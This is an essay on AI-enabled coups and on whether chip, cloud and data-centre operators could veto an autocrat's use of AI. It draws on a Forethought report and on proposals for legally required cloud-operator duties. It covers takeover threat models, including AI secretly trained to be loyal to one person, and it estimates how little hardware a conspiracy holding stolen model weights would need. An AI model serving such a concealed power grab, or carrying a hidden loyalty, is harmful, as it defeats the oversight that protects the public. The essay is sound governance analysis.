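*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought, explains why it could matter who can stop AI systems. Someone who seizes power illegally has always needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers and officials, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. Advanced AI could do much of these people's work. The report identifies three main dangers: AI systems loyal to a single leader, AI systems secretly trained to be loyal to someone, and a small group having exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities.

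If machines replace people who might have refused to help a would-be autocrat, the companies that keep the machines running could restore part of that check on power. An autocrat who needed a large cluster would need cooperation from the facility operator, the cloud operator, the staff and whoever had the model weights. A refusal by any one of them might be enough to stop the plan.

This check is strongest against plans that need enormous amounts of computing, such as training a new frontier model. It is much weaker once a small group has a copy of the model. The trillion-parameter model's 1 TB of weights would fit easily in a rack of 72 current GPUs, which has about 20 TB of GPU memory. Ten such racks would draw about 1.35 MW, which one building with its own generators could supply. If each GPU produced 1,000 tokens per second, the ten racks would generate as much text as roughly half a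 million people typing at once. The quantity of text doesn't measure how useful the work would be, but it suggests that a conspiracy might not need a large landlord's cooperation. The check also depends on someone noticing in time, and the parties who can act fastest can see the least of what the workloads are doing.

If one actor controls every layer, these vetoes disappear, which is a reason for concern. But gathering the layers is weak evidence of bad intentions on its own. Google and SpaceX each have their own data centers and models, and Google also designs its own AI chips. Such companies have ordinary commercial reasons, like Nadella's frustration at spending billions on technology that another company controlled. The evidence would be stronger if an actor gathered the layers while also shutting out outside evaluators, giving a few people secret access to its best models, or replacing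 the staff most likely to object.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar put more weight on having several independent AI systems. They recommend that developers share capabilities with several independent groups, that governments buy military AI from more than one provider, and that countries avoid a single centralized AI project if possible. Building several complete systems removes the vetoes that come from dividing one system among many companies, because each owner can continue without the others. Rival systems protect against an autocrat by giving other people comparable abilities, but their owners can't switch off the autocrat's machines.

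Scattered vetoes also have a serious drawback, because a would-be autocrat can use them too. An autocrat who can't assemble every layer may need only one to stop the AI of a newspaper, an opposition party or a court. Each company with a veto is one more company the autocrat can bribe, threaten or order to use it. An autocrat with a complete system of its own can keep running it while pressuring its opponents' weakest supplier. This weakens the case for spreading vetoes as widely as possible, since a substitute for every layer they use would protect those opponents best.

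Vetoes can also obstruct legitimate authority. An elected government that relies on AI for health care or defense may not want a landlord or cloud company, which voters can't remove, to be able to stop that AI. The Pentagon made a similar argument in its dispute with Anthropic.

Governments could instead set by law when private operators must use their vetoes. Heim and colleagues compare cloud operators to airlines, which must check passengers' identities and deny boarding in certain cases, and to banks, which must act against illicit flows of money. Operators would then cut off customers according to public rules rather than their own judgment. That gives a lawful government a more accountable way to stop dangerous AI, but a later government that ignored the law could use the same system. The rules would also apply only within the law's jurisdiction. Heim and colleagues warn that developers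 may move to countries with weaker oversight. If a site abroad is sufficient for their work, no operator at home can veto it.

The right number of vetoes probably varies by workload. A hospital or an emergency service has good reason to pay for a second site, a second cloud operator and models it can run on its own machines, so that no supplier can extort it by threatening to cut off service. The largest training runs are few and expensive, and stopping one for a week endangers nobody directly. Giving several independent companies the power to stop such a run is easier to justify, especially if the lab gets enough notice to save its work and a court can review the decision afterwards.
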